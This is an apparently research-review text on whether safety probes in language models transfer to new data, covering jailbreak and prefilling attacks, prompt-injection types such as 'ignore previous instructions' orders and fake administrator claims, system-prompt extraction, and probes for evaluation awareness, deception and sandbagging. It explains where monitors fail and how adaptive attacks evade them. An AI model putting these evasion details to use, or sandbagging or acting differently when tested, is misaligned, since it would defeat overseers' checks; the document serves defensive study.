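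Luo and colleagues used the same attention features to train a classifier to predict whether a jailbreak succeeds. It reached an AUROC of 0.875 on a wrapper family left out of training. This is more encouraging than Kirch and colleagues' result, but three of the five families had only two successes each, and all five insert requests into templates.

### Every layer at the last token

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, kept the last token and used all the layers. They studied nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on seven collections of safe and unsafe prompts. At each layer they computed three signed margins, positive on the safe side of a boundary and negative on the unsafe side:

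- The centroid margin is ‖h − μ_unsafe‖ − ‖h − μ_safe‖, where μ is the average activation of a class in training.
- The neighbourhood margin does the same with the average distance to the eight nearest training prompts of each class.
- The linear margin is the score of a logistic regression trained at that layer.

Each kind of margin gives a profile with one number per layer, and 13 summaries describe each profile. Suppose a five-layer model gives the profile (1, 0.5, −1, −2, −1.5). Summaries of level include the final margin (−1.5), the lowest margin (−2) and the share of layers on the unsafe side (3 of 5). One summary of change adds up the moves towards the unsafe side (0.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 3). Summaries of shape include the first layer on the unsafe side (the third) and the total distance moved (3.5). A final logistic regression combines the 39 summaries.

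Sim and Park compared this method with the best single layer and with two simpler ways of combining layers, which both feed one score per layer into a logistic regression. One uses linear margins, and the other uses the activation's position along the line between the two class averages. For each held-out benchmark, they trained on the other six collections, and the single-layer probe used the layer that did best on validation data from those six. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the nine models.

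| Probe | Same seven benchmarks | Held-out benchmark, mean of seven | WildJailbreak held out | ToxicChat held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.751 |
| All layers, class averages | 0.911 | 0.889 | 0.920 | 0.877 |
| All layers, linear margins | 0.954 | 0.889 | 0.965 | 0.799 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 0.898 | 0.990 | 0.798 |

Using all layers adds little on familiar benchmarks but much more on new ones. WildJailbreak is the closest to Doda's test because it is built around jailbreaks. The single-layer probe did particularly badly there on Qwen3-1.7B, with an AUROC of 0.600 against 0.979 for Geometry-Lite, because the layer that looked best on the other six benchmarks was a bad choice for this one.

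The summaries of the profile's level transferred best to held-out benchmarks. Alone, they had a mean AUROC of 0.898, the same as all 39 summaries together, compared with 0.795 for the change summaries and 0.776 for the shape summaries. A prompt's position relative to the boundary at many layers is therefore much more informative than how it moves from one layer to the next.

The kind of margin mattered most on BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF, which Sim and Park had chosen as the hard benchmarks before comparing methods. When they held out each of these, the centroid margin alone did best, with an AUROC of 0.837 against 0.825 for the linear margin and 0.821 for all three margins together. In late layers, the linear margin separated the training classes almost three times as widely as the centroid margin, but it kept only 31% of that separation on the held-out benchmark, while the centroid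 margin kept about 95%. A trained boundary can use any combination of directions that happens to separate the training data, whereas the centroid margin depends only on distances to the two class averages. However, the advantage may be specific to certain data. For the similar method based on class averages, it comes mainly from ToxicChat, and on BeaverTails that method did worse than the linear one (0.733 against 0.767).

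At a 5% false-positive rate, combining layers helped on familiar data, where Geometry-Lite caught 75.0% of unsafe prompts and the best single layer caught 68.6%. On the hard held-out benchmarks, the full method caught only 29.1%, compared with 33.8% for the linear margin alone and 37.5% for the centroid margin alone. Adding the change summaries to the level summaries raised recall from 29.8% to 30.4%, which is too small a gain to rely on.

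### Choosing one layer and one token

Both papers give evidence against choosing a layer or token because it scores best on the training distribution. Neither shows that a deeper layer transfers better. On the hard benchmarks, Sim and Park compare the last layer with the layer chosen by validation, but those benchmarks were represented in the training data. The last layer was slightly better on two of the three Llama models and worse by 0.02 to 0.03 AUROC on all three Gemma models, so which layer is better seems to depend on the model family.

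Doda attributes the misses to the token position, but Sim and Park's probes use only the last token and rank WildJailbreak prompts almost perfectly without having trained on that benchmark. The last token may hold enough information to detect a wrapped request, spread over layers that a single-layer probe doesn't use. The comparison is loose because the jailbreaks differ, a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many prompts at a fixed threshold, and some of the other six benchmarks may also contain jailbreaks.

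It is practical for a probe to read more tokens and more layers at once. The probes in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* do this, and they get worse as they use fewer layers. To test whether the extra tokens or the extra layers help against new templates, an experiment would have to vary them separately on the same jailbreaks, train the probe at every position it reads, and include harmless requests in the same templates.

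## The prefilling study that tied transfer to probe depth, and its withdrawn evidence

The evidence for the best-known claim that deeper safety probes transfer better has been withdrawn. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026), a preprint from June, reported that a probe's ability to catch unseen prefilling attacks depended on its depth. According to a notice on the first page of the second version, dated 10 November 2026, errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results unsupported, but the paper's theoretical corollary still stands.

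The withdrawn numbers now count neither for nor against the idea that depth matters, because corrected code might give the same pattern or no pattern at all. Even with the numbers taken at face value, the rule "use layer 4 or deeper" was weak, which matters because people tend to keep repeating that kind of advice. Some of the test procedures are good, and they don't depend on the numbers.

### A template inside the model's own reply

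Doda and Kirch and colleagues both put the template in the user's message. In a prefilling attack, the attacker instead sends the harmful request unchanged and writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here is". *INSEP* (2026) explains that the model then continues as though it had already agreed. The attacker needs either an interface that lets users write part of the reply or a copy of the model's weights.

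The template here is the planted opening, and a test on "unseen prefills" could involve a small change or a large one. Changing "Sure, here's" to "Sure, here are", for example, hardly changes the template. *INSEP*, which trains models to refuse instead of training a probe, uses 86 openings in training, including numbered steps, headings and code blocks, and other openings in its tests. One test form turns the request into a title, so that the model continues from the middle of a document.

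Mitra placed the probe's readout after the planted opening because a prefill can make a harmful request look harmless if the probe reads at the end of the prompt. After the model generates five tokens, the probe averages their activations at one layer and passes the average to a logistic regression. If the score is above 0.5, the system stops the reply and substitutes a refusal.

### The corollary that still stands

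The corollary is about defences that compare an activation with a reference built from harmless prompts. One such defence, CAST, steers the model towards refusal when the activation h is too unlike the reference R:

intervene if align(h, R) < τ

Here align is the cosine of the angle between h and R, and τ is a threshold, which Mitra set at 0.3. Suppose R points along (1, 0). An activation of (1, 4) has a cosine of about 0.24, so the defence intervenes. If a prefill moves the activation to (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6 and the defence does nothing. According to the corollary, any defence of this form at any single layer misses attacks whose activations look harmless by its own measure. Checking at every generated token doesn't help if the activations keep looking harmless.

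This follows from the definition of the rule, so a coding error can't affect it. But the statement is conditional and doesn't establish whether prefilling moves activations that way. The paper tested this on a related defence, AlphaSteer. In the unsupported results, prefilling moved activations towards the harmless region on Llama-3.1-8B and away from it on Mistral-7B.

The corollary gives no reason to prefer any depth either. Mitra treats a linear probe on the prompt as a special case of it, and a linear probe on generated tokens has the same form, since it flags only activations on one side of a boundary. An attacker who can keep activations on the other side evades the probe whether it is at layer 1 or layer 20. All the study's findings about depth were therefore empirical, and the notice applies to all of them.

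### Fifteen openings for training, twenty for testing

For the larger of two training sets, Mitra combined 40 harmful requests from AdvBench with 15 openings to make 600 prefilled attacks. The set included only 45 harmless examples, 15 with a prefill and 30 without. If all 600 attacks were labeled harmful, a rule that flagged anything with a prefill would be right on 630 of the 645 examples, or 98%. The 15 harmless prefilled examples are matched negatives, but so few may do little to stop a probe from relying on the prefill.

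The test used 20 other openings. Ten use a casual, formal, military or machine-like register and share no meaningful tokens with the training openings. The other ten keep the eager tone of the training openings but use new words, as in "Delighted. Preparing an answer now:". A probe that handles the new words but fails when the tone changes has learned something broader than a word list, though it still hasn't learned to detect harm. If it fails on both sets, it has probably learned particular words.

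However, the same-register group wasn't entirely new. One of its openings, "Sure, jumping in now:", starts with the same word as two of the eight openings in the study's standard attack set. A probe that had learned the word "Sure" could flag this opening without detecting anything about the request. The depth claim was based only on the same-register group, which should have been the easier of the two groups.

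### Counting only the attacks that worked

Many prefilling attacks fail because the model refuses even after the attacker has started its reply with "Sure, here is". A probe that doesn't flag such a reply hasn't missed any harm. Mitra therefore kept only openings that had worked at least 25% of the time on at least one undefended model, and measured detection conditional on harm, which is the share of harmful replies that the probe flagged.

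Invented counts for 40 attempts, 8 of which produced harmful text, show how much this can change.

| | Harmful replies flagged | Refusals flagged | All attempts flagged | Detection conditional on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 6 of 8 | 4 of 32 | 25% | 75% |
| Probe B | 2 of 8 | 28 of 32 | 75% | 25% |

Probe B is three times as good by the usual measure, but it misses most of the attacks that matter. Real probes can behave like B, since Luo and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks scored lower than failed ones.

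The drawback is that a well-defended model produces few harmful replies to count, and if it refuses every request, the rate is zero divided by zero. The averaging method also matters. If the probe catches the only harmful reply from one opening and misses all nine from another, the rate is 50% averaged over openings but 10% averaged over replies. The study averaged over openings in its main comparison and over replies in a later one.

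The results also depend on the judge that decides which replies are harmful. The study mostly used a keyword judge, and Nguyen and colleagues found that keyword judges can greatly overstate success. Prefilling makes this worse because the attacker supplies the compliant words, and the model may follow them with gibberish. In one test, the judge and the probe both read only the first five tokens of the reply. Those tokens often just completed a phrase like "Sure, here's how to", so the same few words could lead the judge to call a reply harmful and the probe to flag it. Mitra recognised the problem and repeated the test with a judge that read 30 tokens.

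### The depth rule on its own terms

Version 1 claimed that probes at layer 2 or shallower failed on new openings, while probes at layer 4 or deeper transferred. It based this claim on seven models with 7 to 31 billion parameters, each probed at the layer where the probe scored best on the training openings.

This mainly compares models rather than depths. Both probes that supported the "deep" half of the rule were on Gemma models, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-12B, so something about that family could explain their success equally well. Layer 4 also isn't deep. It is a twelfth of the way up Gemma-3-12B, which has 48 layers. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28, layer 4 is a seventh of the way up, yet the probe there failed, with an unsupported detection rate of 25%. Mitra calls this an unexplained counterexample. Moving the Qwen probe to layer 19 didn't help, as the unsupported rate then fell to zero.

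The evidence for the "shallow" half was even weaker. According to the unsupported results, between zero and five of the same-register openings produced any harmful text on each model, too few to estimate a detection rate with confidence. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B had none, so their detection rates are undefined, but the paper counted both as failures. Llama-3.1-8B had two.

That leaves Mistral-7B, whose layer-1 probe had an unsupported detection rate of 61%. The paper's pass mark was 30%, so a probe could miss two-thirds of the harmful replies and still count as transferring. Mitra argued that the Mistral probe passed by recognising surface wording. This may be right, but the paper reports no similar check on the two Gemma probes that passed. Only five models have a detection rate, and three of them fit the rule if the same pass mark is applied to all.

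### Harmless requests behind the same prefill

Measuring detection only on harmful cases ignores false positives, so a probe that flags everything scores 100%. The obvious control is to pair harmless requests with the same reply openings. If the user asks how to descale a kettle and the reply begins "Sure, here is", a harm probe should not flag it. Kale and Vishwanath use the same kind of control for prompt injection. In one of their examples, an assistant has just opened a bill it has been asked to pay, and the test cases differ only in the text placed where the injection would go.

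In unsupported results, the study's probes flagged none of 50 plain harmless prompts. With prefilled replies, a probe at layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B separated its training data perfectly but flagged every harmless request outside its training templates, though these results are also unsupported. The layer-1 probe flagged nearly all of those requests too. Llama refused every attack that used the new openings in that test, so there were no harmful replies with which to compare the two depths.

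Mistral-7B gave the best case for depth, because the study compared two layers of the same model on the same openings. In the unsupported results, detection conditional on harm on the same-register openings rose from 64% at layer 1 to 91% at layer 11 of 32. The paper doesn't list the layer-11 probe's false-positive rate, but it can be calculated from the shares of harmless requests flagged by the layer-1 probe, by both probes, and by at least one of them, which the paper does give. Adding the last two and subtracting the first gives about 80% for layer 11, compared with 68% for layer 1, though these figures are just as unsupported. Part of the apparent gain therefore came from flagging more requests, harmful or not. With false-positive rates this high, an operator couldn't use either probe on a service that allows prefills.

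A paired version of this control keeps the opening and changes only the request. Mitra took ten attacks that the Mistral probe had missed and replaced the harmful request in each with a harmless one. In the unsupported results, the probe then flagged nine of the ten. If a probe misses a harmful request but flags a harmless one in the same position, it can't be responding to harm, and a few such pairs are enough to show this.

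### Choosing the layer

The depth rule depends on each model having a single best layer, but Mitra's unsupported layer sweep for Llama gave a perfect AUROC at every layer from 1 to 6. Code that returns the first of several tied layers would report layer 1, so Llama may have counted as a shallow model only because of how the code broke ties. Kale and Vishwanath's rule of choosing the layer nearest the middle would have picked layer 6 instead, which is on the other side of the cut-off.

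The selected layer also changed with the software version and the number of training openings. For Mistral, it was layer 11 in the original run and layer 1 after retraining under newer software versions. When Mitra compared those two layers on held-out openings instead of training data, layer 11 again did better. With 15 training openings instead of one, the selected layer for Llama went from 1 to 15, and three of the four "shallow" models ended up at layer 4 or deeper. All of these layer choices come from the unsupported runs. For Mistral, the main comparison also listed the layer chosen with one training opening beside the detection rate of a probe trained on 15.

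Mitra recommends choosing the layer by its performance on held-out templates instead of its training score. The advice is sound but requires a third set of templates. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and the probe at each layer catches a given new opening half the time by luck. With four openings, the chance that at least one layer catches all four is 1 − (15/16)^32, or 87%, if the layers are independent. The real chance is lower because neighbouring layers behave alike. Even so, a researcher who picks the best layer and reports its score on the same four openings will tend to overstate transfer. With 35 openings, one could train on 15, choose the layer on ten and report results on the last ten.

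A proper test of the depth claim would compare layers within one model at a time, using the same openings at every layer. For each layer, it would measure the detection rate when harm is present and the false-positive rate on harmless requests paired with the same openings. Because the errors were in the evaluation code, whoever runs the test should write the scoring code from scratch.

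## Evaluation-awareness and deception probes that follow prompt format

A safety test is less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested, because it may then behave differently than it would with real users. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and several groups have built probes to detect it. These probes have the same weakness as attack probes, because each class of training examples comes from a few sources with a recognisable format. One study also compares layers of a single model on the same unfamiliar prompts. The prefilling results provided this comparison for attacks, but they have been withdrawn.

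### Crossing format with context

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) addresses a flaw in the usual training data. Evaluation prompts come from benchmarks, with lettered options or a word problem, while deployment prompts come from chat logs, so a probe can separate the two by layout alone. Devbunova therefore built a set of prompts for each combination of format and context. The last two columns show the share of prompts that two kinds of probe classified as evaluation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, numbered here from 0.

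| Format | Context | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Evaluation | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three question benchmarks | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual | Evaluation | Opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual | Deployment | First user messages in ShareGPT, a collection of chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Benchmark | Deployment | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

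For the last row, the language model DeepSeek-V3 turned suitable ShareGPT messages into multiple-choice questions or word problems. For example, a user's question about which foods contain iron might become a question with four options.

The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, 1,076 of each, matched in length. It learned to detect format; with all four groups weighted equally, it identified the format correctly 98% of the time and the context 51% of the time. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote chat messages in an academic tone without changing their structure, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation, so formal language was not the cue.

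This repeats the earlier two-feature example with real prompts, where format replaces the template and context replaces harm. The standard probe followed the format almost every time, as it did in the version with the stronger template signal. The paired probe's training data included all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label.

Devbunova repeated this at ten layers from 8 to 31 and reports the same trend at each. At the five layers with published figures, the standard probe misclassified 94.3% to 94.6% of the deployment prompts in benchmark format, and the paired probe misclassified 4.8% to 7.2%. Changing the training data cut the error by at least 87 percentage points at each of these layers, while changing the layer shifted it by at most 2.4 points. These results cover one property in one model, using linear probes on the last token.

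### What the paired probe may have learned

The paired probe had an easier test than the standard probe. It classified new prompts from the same four groups it was trained on, after an 80/20 split, while the standard probe classified formats missing from its training data. The paired probe's low error shows that a linear boundary can separate these groups by their labels, but not that the boundary would work on prompts from other sources.

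The probe could use several shortcuts. All the deployment prompts come from ShareGPT, in original or rewritten form, and only the rewritten ones contain DeepSeek-V3's wording. The casual evaluation prompts are short opening lines of dialogue with little to mark them as a test (Devbunova calls them an approximation), so the probe may simply detect MuTual text. Unless the train-test split kept each message with its rewrite, some test questions also appeared in training in another format. A stronger test would keep the training data and draw the test prompts for all four groups from new sources.

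It's also debatable whether the standard probe was wrong about the rewritten messages. A multiple-choice question usually is a test, and the model may treat it as one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a § sign to its answer when it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions but only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench requests. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the MMLU rate fell to 0.1%. So format is one of the cues this model uses, although an explicit statement can override it. A probe that responds to format could therefore be a reasonable guide to how the model treats a prompt, even if it is poor at identifying the true context.

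Donnelly and colleagues tested that second possibility by using the sign as the label within each of four benchmarks. They took four directions from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that mentions a real user and one that mentions an AI evaluator. These directions had median AUROCs of only 0.45 to 0.56. One reached 0.931 on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, just before the model began reasoning, but 0.427 at the start of the reasoning. The high score may come from the first word of the BBH prompts, which was either "Answer" or "Make" in this test and predicted the sign on its own with an AUROC of 0.973.

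The same method appears to work better when the two classes come from different datasets. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used the same 16 pairs to build that direction in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The direction separated prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real user messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. A direction that mainly tracks differences between datasets would be expected to succeed between datasets and fail within them, which matches these results. However, the models differ, and Donnelly and colleagues built their directions before the fine-tuning that taught the model to use the sign, which may have weakened those directions.

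### Layers that did make a difference

Heidari and colleagues' results also show that Devbunova's flat layer sweep is not a general rule. In their Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5 at several layers. In Nemotron-49B, when the probe used the last token, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance in the rest. When they averaged over all tokens instead, the middle layers also separated the classes, so the useful depth in that model depended on which tokens the probe read.

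An earlier study, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), suggested that evaluation awareness is clearest well below the middle of the model. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues trained probes on six datasets at every layer of the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B and kept the best layer for each dataset. The four best probes used layer 23 or 24 and had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.83, while one at layer 71 had 0.642. But these probes were trained on different data, so the comparison mixes the effects of depth and data. They also report that their main probe sometimes misclassified real users' maths questions as tests when the questions resembled benchmark problems, an error Devbunova later produced on purpose.

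### Deception probes on another dataset

Deception probes are meant to detect when a model's response is deliberately misleading. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for such probes on Llama-3.3-70B. In a 2026 forum post, a single author tested the approach on five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three of Apollo's collections of honest and deceptive responses. The collections involve role-play, insider trading, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

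The probes' mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out responses from the collection they were trained on. It was 0.468 when they were tested on a different collection, averaged over 30 tests, six per model.

An AUROC well below 0.5 means the probe ranks the two classes backwards. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe trained on role-play had an AUROC of 0.157 on sandbagging, so in about 84% of pairs of one honest and one sandbagging response, the honest response got the higher deception score. Multiplying every score by −1 would raise the AUROC to 0.843, but an operator would need labelled examples from the new dataset to know to do this. Without them, the monitor would mostly flag honest responses.

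All five models reversed the ranking in this direction, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. Those five results average 0.21 and lower the overall mean to 0.468. The other 25 average about 0.52, which is close to chance.

If deceptive answers are longer than honest ones in the first dataset but shorter in the second, a probe that has learned length as a shortcut will rank the second dataset backwards. The author suggests that something like this may have happened, since the role-play responses are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging responses are multiple-choice answers, but the experiment doesn't identify which feature the probe used.

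A probe can also give reversed results without having learned anything relevant. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), which probes for a different property, found that 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91 on one small, highly structured comparison. If the two classes differ along a direction in which activations vary a lot, almost any direction will partly align with it or with its opposite. The forum post gives standard errors of 0.012 to 0.016 for the reversed results, but these account only for variation in the choice of test dialogues. Comparing each probe with random directions at the same layer would show how unusual 0.157 is.

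The author cautions that the results don't disprove Apollo's findings on the 70-billion-parameter model. That model wrote the responses, so the probes on the small models looked for signs of deception in models that were only reading another model's text. The author also tested only one relative depth, 27.5% of the way up each model, and probes at another layer might have transferred better.

### Retraining at another layer

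In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested whether probes transfer poorly between datasets because they read the wrong layer. The tests used Gemma-3-12B (48 layers) and Gemma-3-27B (62 layers), with three datasets: false answers to factual questions, role-play, and answers that contradict the model's own beliefs. Kumar compared probes at the layer that worked best for their training dataset with probes retrained on the same data at the layer that worked best for the test dataset. According to the paper's summary, switching to the test dataset's best layer lowered the mean AUROC across datasets from 0.711 to 0.663 in the smaller model and from 0.602 to 0.574 in the larger one. Kumar concludes that a mismatch between layers doesn't explain the poor transfer.

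The paper's numbers don't fully support this. The individual results for the first condition average 0.575 and 0.418, well below the starting values in the summary. If the individual results are right, retraining at the other layer raised the mean by about 0.09 and 0.16. A better layer may therefore help, but the probes still scored far below the 0.998 or higher that they all reached on their own datasets in these two models.

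Changes of style cause a similar problem. On Gemma-3-27B, a probe trained on plain factual answers had a mean AUROC of 0.485 when the system prompt also asked for a style such as pirate speech or sarcasm. After Kumar added four styles to the training data, the mean on four other styles was 0.983. The added styles account for only 0.06 of this improvement, since the probe trained without them in the second experiment already averaged 0.921 on the same four test styles.

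Kumar attributes the rest of the improvement to the layer, because the first experiment used layer 27 and the second used layer 34. If that is correct, moving seven layers helped much more than adding styles. But the 4-billion-parameter model also improved between the two experiments, from 0.78 to 0.92 on these styles, without added training data. Kumar reports no change of layer for that model, so something else may have changed too. Running both probes at both layers on the same responses would show whether the layer explains the improvement.

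*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) gives a clearer case for a later layer. Probes trained at the prompt on instructed deception had an accuracy on spontaneous deception of 50% at layers 20 and 25, 64% at layer 30, 87% at layer 35 and 85% at layer 40. These figures come from one random seed. A badly placed threshold could also explain an accuracy of exactly 50%, so the probes at layers 20 and 25 may have ranked the responses better than chance. Probes trained and tested on instructed responses were 100% accurate at all five layers, so a developer who ran only that test would have had no reason to prefer layer 35.

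A probe can also use the wrong direction at a layer that contains the information. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a probe trained on other data reached an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, while a probe trained on the sandbagging data reached 0.869 using only 100 directions from the same representation. More training examples of the same kind don't necessarily help. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), transfer to new types of lies held steady up to about 560 training examples and then declined slightly, while performance on the original type kept improving.

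### A change of language

Transfer held up much better when the language changed. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. Wiryadi (2026), in a five-week project, translated the test datasets into Indonesian and ran probes of this kind without retraining them. Mean AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama-3.1-8B, with the probe at layer 12 of 32, and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma-3-12B, with the probe at layer 32 of 48. The drop was about 0.01 in both models, although the probe was a little over a third of the way up Llama and two-thirds of the way up Gemma.

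Translation changes nearly every word but keeps the topic, the order of ideas and most of the layout. The small loss suggests the probes don't depend on particular English words. They could still depend on topic or format, and Wiryadi found a much larger gap of 6% to 13% between the synthetic training data and natural benchmarks.

The choice of harmless examples can also make transfer between languages look better than it is. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) tested English-trained harmfulness probes in other languages on Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. When the harmless prompts were easy to tell from harmful ones, the AUROC was at least 0.977 in every language. When they were harder to tell apart, it fell by an average of 0.276 in languages with little training data, but by only 0.003 in English. The probes used layer 13 in the easy condition and layer 23 in the hard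 one, each chosen for its performance in English, so the deeper layer did not prevent the loss.

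## Prompt-injection probes: near-perfect transfer and the controls that test it

Some of the best transfer results for safety probes concern prompt injection. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained each probe on one type of injection and tested it on five other types. Every probe scored every attack higher than every harmless input.

Their harmless inputs were ordinary texts with nothing added, so the perfect ranking doesn't show whether the probes can distinguish attacks from harmless text that resembles them. Kale and Vishwanath tested injection probes on such text, and standard probes flagged nearly all of it.

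### One injection type for training, five for testing

BASIS uses attention weights instead of the residual stream. When a model processes the last token of a prompt, each attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far. For each head, Qin and colleagues add up the weight on the developer's instructions (S_ins) and the weight on the data that the model has to process (S_data). The head's feature is

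ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its weight on the instructions, 0.2 on the data and 0.2 on formatting tokens. Then ρ is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If an injected command in the data draws 0.3 of the weight away from the instructions, ρ falls to 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38.

The probe is a logistic regression on the ratios from every head in every layer, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. On Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, about ten heads remain for each task. Training selects the heads, so there is no need to choose a layer. For Mistral-Nemo on a summarisation task, the probe kept seven heads, mostly in shallow layers, while one of the most useful heads on Qwen3-8B is at layer 18.

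All the attacks tell the model to output a fixed string, such as "coffee and morning sunshine", instead of doing its task. They come in six types:

- the bare demand
- the demand after line breaks or a separator
- an order to ignore previous instructions
- a false notice that the task is complete
- a combination of the separator, the order and the false notice
- a false claim to speak for the system or an administrator

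Qin and colleagues trained a probe on each type and tested it on all six, in four settings that covered sentiment classification, translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. The AUROC was 1.000 in all 120 tests on a type the probe had not been trained on.

Since AUROC couldn't separate the probes, they also measured log-loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. Probes trained on one type had a log-loss of about 0.15 to 0.27, or a typical p of 76% to 86%. A probe trained on all six types had a log-loss of 0.03 to 0.04, or a typical p of 96% to 97%. Mixed training therefore improved only calibration, and even that gain may not come from the variety of types. The mixed probe probably had about six times as many training examples, and when the penalty on the weights stays the same, more examples produce larger weights and more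 confident scores.

The six types are also much more alike than their names suggest. Every attack comes after the data and ends with the same suffix, an instruction to output nothing else and to omit punctuation, explanation and preamble. Most of the 18 wordings, three per type, also contain the phrase "your entire response must be exactly". A probe that detected only the suffix would pass all 120 tests. Holding out one type is therefore closer to testing a new template from a known family than testing a new attack method.

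Other detectors also did well on the same data. Attention Tracker, an earlier detector that also uses attention weights, had an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models that Qin and colleagues tested, and a language model given only the text averaged 0.985. Qin and colleagues call detecting an injection "essentially trivial" for BASIS.

Their adaptive attacks are better evidence of transfer because they have no fixed template. One method searches for a suffix using the model's gradients, and the other evolves natural-language injections. Both could use the probe's scores to try to evade it. When the attacks targeted the injection-detecting probe, 99 of them took control of the model, and the full system blocked all 99. The system blocks an input only if that probe flags it, so the probe must have flagged every one. This test used a single task on Qwen3-8B, and it too lacked harmless text that looks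 like an attack.

The transfer tests don't cover BASIS's second probe, which predicts whether the model will obey an injection, a target much closer to what Kirch and colleagues tried to predict. The second probe's mean AUROC on attacks was 0.953, but it was trained on a mixture of the same attack types. The first probe's score predicts obedience with an AUROC of only 0.707, so a probe can detect every injection and still predict poorly which ones will work.

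### A leakage detector that reads no activations

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also reports a near-perfect result. Its detector flags attempts to extract an application's system prompt, the hidden instructions that the developer gives the model. When each of four attack families was held out in turn, mean recall on the held-out family was 99.98%, with no false positives.

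Their detector, AdvGuard, analyzes queries rather than the protected model's activations, so it is not a probe. A text classifier first checks each query. AdvGuard then links the query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if they are similar enough, and a small neural network classifies the resulting graph. This network receives only the similarity scores and the pattern of links, not the queries' wording.

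One of the four families paraphrases requests, one optimises them, one uses an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and one mutates existing prompts. But they all tend to send many similar queries, which is what the graph records, so leaving out one family removes little that the network needs.

A fairer harmless comparison would be a user who keeps revising the same request. Nayan and colleagues come closer to this in a separate test that mixed all four families with real multi-turn conversations from the WildChat collection, where the false-positive rate was 3.4% at 98% recall. Neither result shows whether probes on activations transfer.

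### Seven numbers that pass the standard test

Kale and Vishwanath ran six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters on AgentDojo, which includes conversations with many steps. They ran every pairing of a user's task with an attacker's task once with each of six templates. They also ran the user's tasks with no injection, for a total of about 23,000 runs per model.

The six templates belong to roughly two families by wording. Three put a short prefix before the attacker's request: "TODO:", an order to ignore previous instructions, or a marker that imitates a system message. The other three share a formatted block that addresses the model by name and carries the user's signature. One of these adds the tool calls needed for the attack, and another adds a preamble.

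In the standard evaluation, the positive examples are the moments when the agent has just read a tool output that contains injected text. The negatives are the other moments in the same attacked runs. Positives and negatives therefore differ in more than the injection, since they also come at different points in the conversation and follow different tool outputs or messages.

To find out how much those differences give away, Kale and Vishwanath trained a logistic regression on seven numbers:

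- the step number
- the number of messages so far
- the number of tool outputs so far
- whether the latest message is a tool output
- the length of the prompt
- the length of the latest tool output
- the total length of all tool outputs

This baseline had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The standard probes scored between 0.97 and 1.00 across the two settings. The baseline's first four numbers, which describe only the position in the conversation, reached 0.80 to 0.86 by themselves. The lengths contributed the rest of the baseline's score, because an injection makes the tool output longer.

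So a classifier with no access to the text or the model can also transfer to unseen applications, because AgentDojo places its injections at predictable moments in every application. Kale and Vishwanath cite Li and colleagues, who similarly found that metadata alone perfectly separated the two classes for a web agent that works with both images and text.

### Clean twins and look-alikes

Kale and Vishwanath built harder test cases by changing only what the agent reads at a given point in a task. A clean twin is the same point without the injection. A harmless look-alike keeps the formatted block but replaces the attacker's request with a notice, for instance that a planning review has moved to Friday. A harmless instruction is a plain sentence for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. A monitor should flag none of these, but it should flag a plain-text attack,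 which keeps the attacker's request and drops the formatting.

Their standard probe is a linear probe that Dong and colleagues developed for AgentDojo. It reads the last formatting token before the agent's reply. They compared it with a regularised logistic regression on the same data, and with the same regression after adding matched negatives, so the middle column below separates the effect of the classifier from that of the data. The figures are medians over the six models at a threshold of 0.5, in applications included in the training data.

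| Known applications | Standard probe | Regression, standard data | Regression, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Harmless look-alikes flagged | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90% | 81% | 33% |
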